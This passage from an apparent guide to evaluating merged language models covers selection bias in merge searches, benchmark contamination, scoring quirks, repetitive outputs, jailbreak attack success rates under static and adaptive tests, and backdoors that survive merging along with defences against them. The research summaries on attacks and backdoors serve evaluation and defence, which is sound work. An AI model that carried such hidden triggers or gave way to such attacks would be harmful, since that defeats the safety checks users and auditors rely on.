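The evolved Japanese mathematics merge scored 52.0% on a test where its best parent scored 30.0%. A developer who sees those numbers might decide that the merge is ready to answer students' questions on a tutoring website. That decision assumes that:

1. The score reflects the merge's real accuracy, not luck in picking it from many candidates.
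2. The parents had not seen the test questions during training.
3. The test marks answers in a way that matches what the students need.
4. The merge also behaves acceptably in situations that the test leaves out.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true. The first two are especially doubtful for merges, because a search scores hundreds of candidates and the parent models often come from people the developer doesn't know.

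### Luck in choosing the winner

The search run by Akiba and colleagues built 1,000 merges, scored them all on the same 1,069 questions and kept the one with the highest score. A merge with a true accuracy of 52% will rarely score exactly 52% on a particular set of questions. The typical deviation, or standard error, is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,069) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

Suppose all 1,000 candidates were equally good and their errors were independent. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would score about 5 points too high, or 57%, without being better than the rest. A smaller search would not help much, since the best of 100 candidates would still score almost 4 points too high.

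In practice the inflation is smaller, because merges of the same parents with similar coefficients get mostly the same questions right. Questions that happen to suit all the candidates don't help one beat the others. If the candidates' scores had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the inflation would fall to about 2.2 points. Differences in the candidates' true accuracy also reduce the inflation. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points and their errors were independent, the winner would be selected mostly for its true accuracy, and its score would be only about 1.4 points too high.

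The separate test removes this bias, because the winner was as likely to be unlucky as lucky on its 250 questions. But with so few questions, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the merge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 58%. That range is clearly above the best parent's 30%, but it is too wide to rank the merge against GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model that scored 50.4%, with four fewer correct answers than the merge.

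The test stops being a safeguard if the developer also uses it to choose between models. For the layer stacks, Akiba and colleagues tried every combination and order of the parents, with six ordered pairs for three parents, and reported the best scores. If all six stacks were equally good and the test scores decided which pair was best, luck would add almost 4 points to the reported score. The best stack beat its better parent by only 6.4 points.

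### Questions that a parent has already seen

A separate test is also unreliable if the model was trained on its questions, a problem known as *contamination*. A merged model can inherit memorised answers as well as skills from a parent, so a developer can produce a contaminated model without training on any test questions.

A search scored on questions that a parent model was trained on can favour recipes that preserve memorised answers over recipes that preserve the ability to solve new problems. Akiba and colleagues therefore did not use GSM8K's training questions for their search. But anyone can also download the English originals of the test questions they used instead. The training data of the two mathematics parents is not public, so outsiders can't rule out that either model was trained on those originals.

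The Open LLM Leaderboard showed what can happen when thousands of people merge each other's models. Hugging Face, the company that hosts the models, set it up so that every model would face the same questions under the same conditions, as it recalls in Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. In *Brainstorming*, a discussion on the leaderboard's site, a user complained that models made by merging and preference training had taken over the top ranks at every size. A member of the leaderboard's staff agreed that there was "an issue with data contamination". Another participant listed the largest improvement that any fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B had made over the original on each of the six tests:

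| Test | What it covers | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 35.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 30.6 |
| ARC | School science | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 5.1 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 4.2 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 1.1 |

If a single model had made all these gains, GSM8K and TruthfulQA would account for nearly three-quarters of the rise in its average score. A model could therefore move up the leaderboard with little more knowledge than Mistral-7B. These gains do not prove contamination, because legitimate mathematics training can also raise a GSM8K score a lot.

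*The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, by a user called rishiraj, describes how one suspect model spread. The model, Marcoroni-7B-v3, was a fine-tuned version of a merge, and users suspected that it had been trained on GSM8K test questions. The leaderboard never flagged it, and many people used it as a parent. By the time it disappeared from Hugging Face, its descendants appeared throughout the leaderboard. Another participant found that it was an ancestor of Beagle14-7B, a merge by Maxime Labonne, who writes popular tutorials on merging. Labonne had made an earlier merge descended from Marcoroni-7B-v3, somebody else had fine-tuned that merge, and the fine-tuned version had then gone into Beagle14-7B. Labonne replied that he was embarrassed to have inadvertently spread contaminated models, and that all of them, including his own, should be flagged.

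Nobody in that discussion proved Marcoroni was contaminated. The developer of one of its suspected ancestors objected to what he called a witch hunt. He argued that flagging every model with the same problem would affect the whole top 50 among 7-billion-parameter models, and that a few memorised mathematics questions could not explain a two-point gain on ARC. Labonne also thought the merges seemed to perform better than the uncontaminated models. A model can improve and also memorise test questions, and its leaderboard score doesn't separate the two.

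### Automerger

Labonne also ran an experiment called Automerger, which merged models from the leaderboard automatically. According to *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, the program picked two of the top 20 models at random and merged them, using SLERP 40% of the time and DARE-TIES 60% of the time, always with the same settings. If a merged model scored well enough to enter the top 20, it could be picked for later merges. This is a simple evolutionary search with the leaderboard average as its fitness function. Akiba and colleagues predicted that its models would overfit, meaning that they would get better at the leaderboard's tests without improving equally at other tasks.

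One of the program's merges, YamshadowExperiment28-7B, had been the top 7-billion-parameter model on the leaderboard for a week when Labonne wrote about it in *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*. He did not find it smarter than his other successful merges. It failed several mathematics and reasoning problems, and it sometimes produced stray formatting markers. On a second leaderboard with partly different tests, it ranked ninth among Automerger's own models, although the scores were close. Labonne concluded that it "might overfit", which did not surprise him after randomly merging 156 models.

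His trials were informal, and the merge did well on one test that was not part of the leaderboard. On EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, it beat several much larger models, including a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters. Selection for leaderboard scores had evidently not ruined the model, but users could not have learned about the stray markers from its first place on the leaderboard.

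Hugging Face responded to the large number of merges by hiding them from the leaderboard's default view. gate369, a developer of high-scoring merges, objected in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that this made merging look disreputable. In 2024 the company introduced a new version of the leaderboard with harder tests, and *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places. The merge filter still depended on what uploaders declared, and a user complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that some uploaders were passing off merges as trained models. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had been retired.

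### What counts as a correct answer

Even when a model has never seen the questions, its score depends on how the scoring software marks its answers. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 leaderboard submissions because its software had been rejecting correct mathematics answers written in an unexpected format. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, although none of the models had changed.

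The Japanese mathematics score also depended on the language of the answer, because correct reasoning in English earned no marks. The WizardMath parent solves 83.2% of GSM8K's problems in English, but it scored 18.4% on the Japanese test. The mathematics parent in the 13-billion-parameter experiment scored 72.3% in English and 8.0% in Japanese. These models could do this kind of mathematics, but they lost marks both for misunderstanding the Japanese and for answering in English. Part of the merge's gain therefore came from answering in Japanese, but the size of that part is unclear because Akiba and colleagues don't count the failures of each kind.

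Students in Japan would value that change. But a developer who wanted a model that was better at mathematics would have to mark each answer with and without the language rule to see how much of the gain came from better mathematics.

The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. The nine-task Japanese suite that Akiba and colleagues used to measure general ability includes the same mathematics test but runs it differently, for instance by showing the model worked examples first.

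| Model | Akiba and colleagues' procedure (%) | Japanese suite's procedure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 9.6 | 29.6 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 18.4 | 38.8 |
| Abel (parent) | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Evolved weight mix | 52.0 | 50.0 |

The merge scored about the same under both procedures, but its lead over the best parent shrank from 22 points to 11, and the best parent changed from Abel to WizardMath. The claim that the merge "gained 22 points in mathematics" is therefore true under only one of the procedures.

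### Gains on tasks outside the search

The best reply to these doubts is that the evolved merge also improved on tasks that the search never scored. It scored 89.5 on a Japanese reading-comprehension test, against 84.6 for the best parent, and 77.7 on quiz questions, where no parent had scored above 69.0. A model that had merely adapted to the 1,069 mathematics questions should not have improved on other tasks. Akiba and colleagues suggest that optimising for something other than a popular leaderboard sometimes improves general ability more than optimising for the leaderboard itself.

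The evidence from the evolved image model is similar. The model scored 51.2 on 50 questions about photographs with Japanese content, which came from a different collection than the questions used in the search. The original image model scored 41.1 and a TIES merge without any search scored 46.5, so about half of the improvement came from merging itself.

This is good evidence that the search did more than fit the questions it used, but the improvement was uneven across tasks. The nine-task average rose from 66.1 for the Japanese parent to 70.5 for the merge, and half of that rise came from the mathematics test. The average of the other eight tasks rose from 70.6 to 73.1. The score fell from 72.1 to 65.7 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A company that needed a model to check claims against documents might therefore be better off with the parent, even though the merge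 has the higher average.

The improvement was also inconsistent. When Akiba and colleagues repeated the search with normalised coefficients, the merge did almost as well in mathematics, but its general average was 65.9, slightly below the Japanese parent's. The evolved weight mix of 13-billion-parameter models scored 59.7, compared with 60.2 for its Japanese parent. A developer therefore can't assume that a search that succeeds at its target task will bring broader gains.

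### Answers that never end

All the tests so far measure whether an answer is right, but a user also needs the answer to make sense and to stop. Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that their merged models sometimes gave responses that "lacked logical coherence". They also warn that the models could produce factually flawed answers, because the study didn't include instruction tuning or alignment. They don't say how often the incoherent responses occurred, and readers can't infer this from the mathematics score.

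In *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured a more specific failure, in which a model repeats itself over and over. They used several standard methods to merge two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, one specialised in mathematics and one in science. The parents almost never repeated themselves on GSM8K, but the merged models did so in nearly 100% of their answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

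| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 95.4 | 74.6 | 48.2 |
| Science parent | 96.0 | 78.0 | 61.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.6 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| TIES | 24.4 | 74.4 | 57.4 |
| DARE-TIES | 27.4 | 76.2 | 73.3 |

The task-arithmetic merge failed on almost three-quarters of a set of school problems that were easy for both parent models. A developer who tested it only on AIME and BBH would see only that it had kept its skill at contest mathematics and become much better at general reasoning.

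A merged model can keep a skill without using it reliably, as Lin and colleagues found with 14-billion-parameter models. The parents solved about 94% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, while the task-arithmetic merge solved 71.5%. When any success in several attempts counted, the merge solved 96.1%, close to the parents' 97.5%. The merge could therefore solve most of the problems it had failed at first, but a user would normally give it only one attempt.

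A high accuracy score can also hide the repetition. Lin and colleagues report that the 14-billion-parameter merges repeated themselves in nearly all their GSM8K answers too, yet got more than 70% right. If both figures are accurate, most of the correct answers contained repeated text. A student might get the right number followed by pages of repetition, and the developer would pay to generate all of it.

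Lin and colleagues argue that merging slightly distorts the probabilities of the next token, and that these distortions build up over a long answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-billion-parameter merges did well on contest problems, which normally need longer reasoning than school problems. The failure also may not be typical, because Lin and colleagues were promoting their own merging method, which kept repetition to 0.2%, and ran the rival methods with standard settings instead of tuning them for these parents. Their results for a pair of 8-billion-parameter models also contain an error, since one table shows a DARE-TIES merge solving 50.1% of GSM8K at the first attempt and another shows it solving only 5.7% with several attempts. The results are therefore better evidence that a merge can fail in this way than of how often merges do.

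### Safety scores that hold only for simple requests

Capability benchmarks also leave out refusal, and a static refusal test covers only part of it. Ma and colleagues ran adaptive tests on some of their SkillSafe-Bench merges, which add a mathematics skill or an uncensored one to safety-trained models. The table gives attack success rates for 50 harmful requests, each tried once as written and then under an adaptive attack. The number after each mathematics merge is its merge coefficient.

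| Model | Static test (%) | Adaptive test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, unmerged | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen, mathematics, 0.6 | 10 | 28 |
| Qwen, mathematics, 1.0 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmerged | 20 | 22 |
| Llama, mathematics, 0.6 | 6 | 12 |
| Llama, mathematics, 1.0 | 4 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B, unmerged | 50 | 50 |
| Mistral, mathematics, 0.6 | 64 | 54 |
| Mistral, mathematics, 1.0 | 58 | 56 |

The Qwen and Llama merges look similar in the static test, but at a coefficient of 1.0 the adaptive attack succeeded on 36% of requests against Qwen and 10% against Llama. With only 50 requests, the plausible ranges are 24% to 50% for Qwen and 4% to 21% for Llama, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At a coefficient of 0.6, the ranges overlap. When Ma and colleagues ran the attack for longer, it succeeded on 40% of requests against a Qwen mathematics merge but still only 12% against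 a Llama one.

A second kind of attack produced a larger difference. It is a harder test than making each request once, although it isn't strictly adaptive because it does not adjust to the model. It succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests against the Qwen mathematics merges and on 22% to 24% against the Llama merges. A mathematics merge of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, had the lowest static attack success rate of all the models tested, at 2%, but the second attack succeeded on 60% of requests against it.

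The merges inherited this weakness from their base models. The second attack succeeded on 64% of requests against the unmerged Gemma, and the adaptive attack succeeded more often against the unmerged Qwen than against its mathematics merges. The static test did not detect the weakness in either the base models or the merges.

Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to headline a general gap between static and adaptive results only if it averaged more than 15 points. It didn't, because the gap was large for some models but close to zero for Llama and Mistral. They acknowledge this and instead conclude that static safety doesn't predict robustness to attack. A low rate of compliance with plain requests was little help in predicting which models would resist attack. A high rate was more informative, since the Mistral models that complied with most plain requests also did so under attack. A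 developer can therefore reject a merge that fails a static refusal test, but passing the test isn't enough to approve it.

Testing with one adaptive attack isn't enough to show that a merge is safe either. A mathematics merge of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, had a rate of 14% under both plain requests and the second attack, but 32% under the adaptive attack. The Gemma merge had a rate near zero under the adaptive attack and 60% under the second. Ma and colleagues think their adaptive attack worked badly on Gemma at the budget they gave it. A developer who ran only that attack would have concluded that the Gemma merge was very safe.

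### Heavy use and shown reliability

When test results leave so much uncertain, a developer might check whether other people already use a merge. Akiba and colleagues note that two well-known software packages now include their search method and that it "is being used practically". Automerger's top model also attracted users, with 23 likes and a count of about 4,070, apparently downloads, listed on Hugging Face.

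Download counts measure interest. A download may come from someone who tried the model once and gave up on it, someone who relies on it every day, someone who used it as a parent for another merge, or an automated script, and each counts the same. High leaderboard scores also attract downloads, so a count may partly reflect the score that the developer was trying to check. Marcoroni-7B-v3 was popular as a parent because it scored well, and each merge built from it made it look more established without testing it any further.

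To judge a merged model's reliability from use, a developer would need to know how many requests it handled, how many of its answers were wrong, incoherent or unsafe, and how people found the failures. The same figures for the model it replaced would show whether users were better off. A tutoring company could collect both sets of figures by giving the merged model to a random half of its students for a month and having teachers check a sample of answers from each half.

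## What an audit of a combined model can establish

A clinic that wants to use a merged model to answer patients' questions could hire an examiner to audit the model. *Auditability* is how far an examiner can establish what a combined model does and how its developer made it. The examiner may be able to establish only one of these. A developer's complete record of how they made a model may not reveal that it is unsafe, and an examiner might test a model thoroughly without learning where it came from.

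### The parents, the recipe and the finished model

An audit can examine the parents, the recipe and the search that chose it, or the finished model.

| What the examiner audits | What they need | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | The base model and each parent, in a form they can run | Which skills and defects each parent could pass on |
| The recipe and the search | The settings, the fitness function, its questions and a log of the candidates | What the developer selected for, and how much luck may have inflated the winner's score |
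| The finished model | The released weights, with the prompt and settings that users will get | How the model responds to the tests |

Patients talk only to the finished model, so tests of that model matter most. The parent models and the search log help the examiner decide what to test. If one parent complies with harmful requests, or if the fitness function counted only correct answers, the examiner has reason to test refusals more heavily.

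A recipe can mislead even when the developer reports it honestly. Choudhary and colleagues also merged their two Gemma models with SLERP. The merging software replaces SLERP's arc with a straight line when the two sets of weights are almost parallel, as they were here. The "SLERP" merge scored within half a point of the plain average on every test. An examiner comparing the recipes by name would expect two different models.

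### Do safe parents make a safe merge?

A developer might argue that the merge needs only a light check, such as a short list of harmful requests:

1. Every parent passed its safety tests.
2. Merging adds no training data.
3. The merged model therefore has no source of harmful behaviour that the parents lacked.

Ordinary merges of closely related models give this argument some support. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairwise merges of five specialist models on AdvBench, a fixed list of harmful requests. The average attack success rate was 0.0% for both the 7-billion-parameter and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Merging can even make a specialist model safer, as Thakkar and colleagues found with their medical and financial models.

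*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) makes a related argument about merging an instruction-tuned model with its own base model. Anyone can already download the base model, so a merge that is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone" would add no new risk. In tests on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, as the share of base weights rose, hazardous-knowledge scores stayed about the same, but scores on ToxiGen, the test of toxic statements, fell towards the base model's level, roughly 43 to 60%.

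Comparing the merge's safety with the base model's would not help the clinic much. If the merge is to replace an instruction-tuned model, the clinic needs to know whether the merge is as safe as that model. A merge may also follow instructions much better than the base model does, which would make the same hazardous knowledge easier to use.

A statement that every parent passed its tests may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a parent complies with none of 300 harmful requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The parents may also have passed different tests. Choudhary and colleagues merged two Gemma models that would each have passed a test of its own safety skill, but the merged models kept only the ability to refuse.

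Mixing weights adds no training data, but a model can lose its refusals without further training, as abliteration shows. An evolutionary search also brings in information from data, because it uses the scores of hundreds of candidates to decide which weights to keep.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises anyway, because a model's behaviour is not linear in its weights. Suppose two parent models each compute a warning signal by multiplying an input by one weight and then by another. Both weights are 1 in the first parent and −1 in the second, so the signal equals the input in both, because the minus signs cancel. Averaging the parents makes both weights 0, and the merged model loses the warning. Siblings rarely differ this much, which helps explain why ordinary merges often score near their parents.

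*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that parent models built to pass safety checks individually can produce an unsafe merge.

A merge of closely related models will often be about as safe as its parents. The clinic needs the audit to catch the cases where it isn't, and a short list of requests is unlikely to find them. Good results from the parents can help the examiner decide where to spend time, but they don't justify leaving out a whole type of test.

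### Backdoors and defences against them

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A backdoor in a parent model can survive merging, and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

One defence is to average the suspect model with others. If only one of n parents contains the backdoor, plain averaging divides the weight changes behind it by n, while skills that all the parents share remain. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Here's a Free Lunch*, mainly on BERT, a small language model that they trained to classify text. They made five copies, each with a different backdoor that made the model give a label chosen by the attacker.

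On a test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, the triggers worked 95.0% of the time on average. After Arora and colleagues averaged all five copies with one clean model, the triggers worked 23.1% of the time, and accuracy on normal reviews did not fall. The rate for the clean model alone was 18.4%, because it sometimes gave the attacker's label by mistake. Across four datasets, averaging reduced the attack success rate by about 75%. Averaging also worked on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, though again mostly for classifying text.

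The result depended on how many clean models went into the average and what they had learned. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues merged one backdoored film-review model with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. With one clean model, the trigger still worked between 78.0% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model. With three, it worked 13.1% of the time. Averaging was also less effective against the backdoor when the backdoored parent had trained for longer than the clean one. In the worst such case, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time.

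Averaging also helps less when several parents share the same backdoor. If three of six parents shared one, averaging would leave half of the change in place. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) proposes exchanging whole components between models instead of averaging them. It reports that this blocks backdoors with fewer models than averaging requires, and still works when some of the models share a backdoor.

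Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, tried to remove the harmful weight changes more selectively. Their method looks for entries in the task vectors that it should drop, so that the merged model uses the base model's weights there. It chooses them with two masks:

1. One mask covers entries where the tasks interfere with each other. The method adjusts it to make the merged model more confident on ordinary, unlabelled images.
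2. The other covers entries that may belong to a backdoor. Since the developer doesn't know the trigger, the method creates an artificial disturbance for each task and adds it to the images. It then looks for entries that are especially sensitive to this disturbance.
3. The method adjusts the two masks in turn, then sets the masked entries to zero and merges what remains.

Yang and colleagues tested this on six image classifiers built from CLIP. Two had backdoors, the one that recognises aerial scenes and the one that identifies land use from satellite images. All figures in the table are percentages.

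| Model | Accuracy, six tasks | Attack success, aerial scenes | Attack success, land use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clean models | 91.2 | 42.1 | 24.4 |
| Separate models, two with backdoors | 89.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Plain average | 71.5 | 86.2 | 100.0 |
| Fisher merging | 76.3 | 24.5 | 94.6 |
| Most accurate earlier merge | 85.9 | 46.0 | 95.7 |
| Subspace masking | 85.2 | 43.4 | 85.6 |

Compared with the most accurate earlier merge, masking lowered the average attack success rate on the two tasks from 70.8% to 64.5% and reduced accuracy by less than one point. The rate on aerial scenes was close to that of a clean model, but the trigger still worked more than 85% of the time on land use, so the model can't be considered repaired. Fisher merging, an older method that gives more weight to parameters that matter more to each parent, had a lower average attack success rate (59.6%) but was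 much less accurate.

When four of the six parents had backdoors, masking lowered the average rate on their tasks from 44.5% to 34.0%. Both rates are lower than with two backdoored parents because the two added tasks had low rates under both methods, so they aren't evidence that a merge becomes safer when more of its parents have backdoors.

Plain averaging did badly here. It worked well for Arora and colleagues, probably because their clean parents did the same task as the backdoored parent, or a very similar one. In the image experiment, no other parent had learned to classify land use. When Yang and colleagues added a clean model for each of the two backdoored tasks, averaging lowered the attack success rate over all six tasks from 53.8% to 29.5%, and masking lowered it to 24.5%. People usually merge models to combine different skills, so they often won't have a clean parent for each skill.

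Yang and colleagues also found that a backdoor could affect tasks whose own parent models were clean. On house numbers, the attack success rate was 36.2% for the separate clean model and 73.2% for the plain average. Ordinary mistakes may explain some of that rise, because the average classified only 66.0% of normal house numbers correctly. With masking, accuracy rose to 92.7%, but the attack success rate was still 47.1%.

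Ma and colleagues point out that the safety evidence for this method and several similar ones came from static tests. It's also unclear how well masking would work on other kinds of model. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), which studies image-generating models, explains that developers would have to redesign the disturbances and masks for them. For all these defences, the researchers could measure attack success because they had planted the triggers themselves. The clinic's examiner could apply the same defence, but couldn't measure whether it had worked without knowing the trigger.

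### Safety tests in the fitness function

A developer who wants the search to preserve refusals has good reason to include them in the fitness function, as Hammoud and colleagues did.

The way the developer combines the scores can change which candidate is chosen. Suppose candidate A answers 60% of medical questions correctly and refuses 80% of harmful requests, while candidate B scores 55% and 84%. A wins by 140 to 139 if the developer adds the two scores, but B wins if the developer requires at least 82% refusal. The developer could also keep the two goals separate, which the software library from Minut and colleagues allows. The search then returns a range of candidates, and the developer has to decide openly how many correct answers to give up for more refusals. Whichever rule they use, the score should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get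 full marks on the harmful ones.

Once the search has used a safety test to choose a winner, the winner's result on that test is no longer independent evidence of its safety. Suppose all 1,000 candidates would comply with 5% of harmful requests in general, and the search tests each one on the same 200 requests. A typical candidate would comply with ten. If the candidates' errors were independent, the best one would probably comply with only one or two, so it would look at least five times safer than it is. Shared errors would make this effect smaller, as they do with accuracy scores.

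A separate test corrects for picking the best-scoring candidate only if the developer uses it once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why reusing it makes the results unreliable. If the developer fixes the list of candidates in advance, a standard statistical correction can account for picking the best. The correction doesn't work when earlier results influence which candidates come later, as they do in every generation of an evolutionary search. It also fails when a developer responds to a failed audit by changing a merge coefficient and resubmitting the model, because after several rounds the developer has fitted the model to the audit.

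Dwork and colleagues offer a partial solution, a program called Thresholdout that limits what the developer learns from the held-back test. It compares a candidate's scores on the open and held-back tests. If the two are close, it reports only that they are, and otherwise it returns a score with random noise added. Each check reveals so little about the held-back questions that the developer can safely reuse them many more times. Dwork and colleagues prove this for questions drawn independently from a single source, so the guarantee covers more questions of the same kind but not new kinds of attack.

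Testing on new questions corrects for luck, but not for covering too few types of test. A search that rewards refusing plain requests may find a model that refuses other plain requests but still gives in to a persistent user. The developer should therefore keep some types of test out of the search, as well as some questions. A different judge is also useful, because a search that relies on one classifier can favour answers that the classifier wrongly accepts.

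### Routing between intact models

The clinic could avoid some of these difficulties by using a router to choose between the original models. An examiner could test each model separately and use the results to calculate a limit on what the system can do. Suppose the router sends each request to one of three models, and each model always gives the same answer to the same request. If the models comply with 10, 12 and 8 of 400 harmful requests, the system can comply with no more than 30 of them, however badly the router chooses. The examiner can't calculate such a limit for a merge of the same models.

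The system can also log which model answered each request. If a patient receives dangerous advice, the developer can look up the model responsible, send it the same request, and remove it if necessary. When weights are merged, a log can't show which parent was responsible, because all the parents may have contributed to every step of the answer.

However, the limit of 30 applies only to those 400 requests, and only if a single model handles each one. A coordinator such as TRINITY passes one model's output to another. The second model receives text that its separate tests did not include, and a harmful task may reach the models in parts that look harmless. The examiner therefore also has to test the whole system, and the log has to include the messages between models.

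Routing leaves a backdoor at full strength in its original model, whereas averaging might weaken it. But the developer of a routed system can remove a suspect model without changing the others. Components can be tested and removed separately like this only if each is a complete model. An examiner can't, for example, put a patient's question to a single expert block inside a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral.

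### Auditing a three-parent merge

Suppose the clinic's patients speak Portuguese, and a developer offers the clinic a merge of three 8-billion-parameter models with the same base. One parent is a general assistant with safety training, one is a medical model, and one is a Portuguese model from an uploader nobody at the clinic knows. The developer ran 500 trials using DARE-TIES and chose the candidate that correctly answered the most questions out of 300 medical questions in Portuguese. The examiner has the base model, the parents, the recipe and the search log.

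The examiner should give every behavioural test to the base model and the parents as well as to the merge.

| Test | What it could reveal | What a pass would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the merge from the recipe and compare the weights | An undeclared parent or a later change | Whether the declared parents are safe |
| Inspect the search log | A fitness function without safety tests, or final test questions that the search also used | How the winner behaves |
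| Ask 500 new medical questions in Portuguese | A score that luck or memorised answers had inflated | How well it handles patients' vaguer questions |
| Read 200 complete answers | Repetition, the wrong language or confused reasoning | Rare faults |
| Make plain harmful requests, mixed with harmless medical questions | Lost refusals, or refusal to answer ordinary patients | Resistance to persistent users |
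| Run several adaptive tests in Portuguese and English | Refusals that fail under pressure, or in only one language | Attacks that the testers did not try |
| Ask it to rank medical situations by danger | Refusals that work while judgement has failed | Judgement in situations unlike the examples |
| Search for triggers in the parents and the merge | Some backdoors | Backdoors with other triggers |

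The search log would already show that the fitness function contained no refusal test, so the developer could not tell whether the winning recipe weakened the general assistant's refusals. Checking the parents' weights for signs of abliteration might expose a bad parent, but a parent that passed this check could still be bad.

Reading complete answers finds faults that automatic scoring can miss. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes simple merges whose answers begin with a refusal but then give part of the harmful information, often with toxicity scores too low for the classifier to flag. A program that checks only for an opening refusal would count such an answer as safe. But people can read only a limited number of answers. If one answer in 100 has a serious fault, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no faulty answers. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is 82%.

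The trigger search gives the weakest assurance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion possible two-word triggers. Testing them all at ten per second would take about eight years, and a real trigger might be longer than two words. The clinic might therefore decide not to use a parent from an unknown uploader, even if the merge passes every test.

If the merge fails a test, the examiner can try to find out which parent is responsible. Suppose the merge complies with 2% of harmful requests in English and 9% in Portuguese. The examiner rebuilds it without the Portuguese parent, and the Portuguese rate falls to 3%. This suggests that the Portuguese parent caused the failures but doesn't prove it, because removing that parent also changes which signs TIES selects, and therefore how much of the other two parents the merge keeps. Testing the Portuguese parent on the same requests would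 give more direct evidence.

The developer might then lower that parent's coefficient and resubmit the merge. That would be a new model, so the examiner would have to repeat the behavioural tests. They would also need new harmful requests, because the developer would have used the old ones to choose the coefficient.

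## How a model's ancestors can be identified from its behaviour or weights

The clinic's examiner had the parent models and the recipe, and could check them by rebuilding the merge. Someone who downloads a merged model often has neither. The uploader may not name the parents, or may present the merge as a model they trained themselves, which users of the Open LLM Leaderboard complained about. An examiner then has to work out where the model came from by comparing its answers or weights with those of other models.

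### Four claims about ancestry

Suppose the examiner suspects that a model called P was used in the clinic's merge. This could mean four things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | What the examiner has to rule out |
|---|---|
| The merge and P are related | They are similar by chance, or because their developers used similar training data |
| The merge descends from P | P descends from the merge, or both descend from the same base model |
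| P is one of the merge's several parents | P is a more distant ancestor, or the merge's only parent |
| The full recipe is known | Other parents, coefficients or training steps would give the same weights |

How much of a model's ancestry needs to be proved depends on why it is being traced. Leaderboard users who worried about memorised test answers only needed to show that Beagle14-7B descended from Marcoroni-7B-v3, an ancestor further back than its parents. An examiner who wants to rebuild a merge without one suspect parent needs the whole recipe.

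### Comparing answers

Many companies offer a model only through an online service, so outsiders can prompt it but can't see its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. Fine-tuning usually leaves many of a model's word choices unchanged, and the test relies on this.

1. Collect prompts. Nikolić and colleagues had five language models write unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". They avoided sentences with an obvious next word, which almost any model would complete in the same way.
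2. Measure agreement. Give every prompt to the target model and to the candidate ancestor, and compare only the next token. The agreement is the share of prompts on which the two choose the same token.
3. Set a baseline. Measure the target's agreement with several control models that are known not to be its ancestors.
4. Test the lead. For each control, a z-test gives the probability that luck alone would put the candidate this far ahead.
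5. Correct for the number of tests. With m comparisons and a 5% error level, the smallest of these probabilities must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. This is the Holm-Bonferroni method. The candidate has to pass every comparison.

If there are several candidates, the examiner takes the one with the highest agreement and tests it against the other candidates as well as the controls.

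Nikolić and colleagues tried this on over 600 Hugging Face models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, which they split into two benchmarks by size. Precision is the share of reported ancestors that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose ancestor the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1–4B models (%) | Recall, 1–4B models (%) | Precision, smaller models (%) | Recall, smaller models (%) |
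|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 81 | 95 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 86 | 94 | 68 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 89 | 92 | 77 |

With 3,000 prompts, the reported precision is 90 to 95% and the reported recall is 80 to 90%. More prompts raise recall but, unusually for a statistical test, lower precision, because with a large sample the test can also detect small similarities between models that have no common ancestor.

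Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and code. Two medical models may agree often because both use medical vocabulary, and if all the controls are general models, that agreement looks like ancestry.

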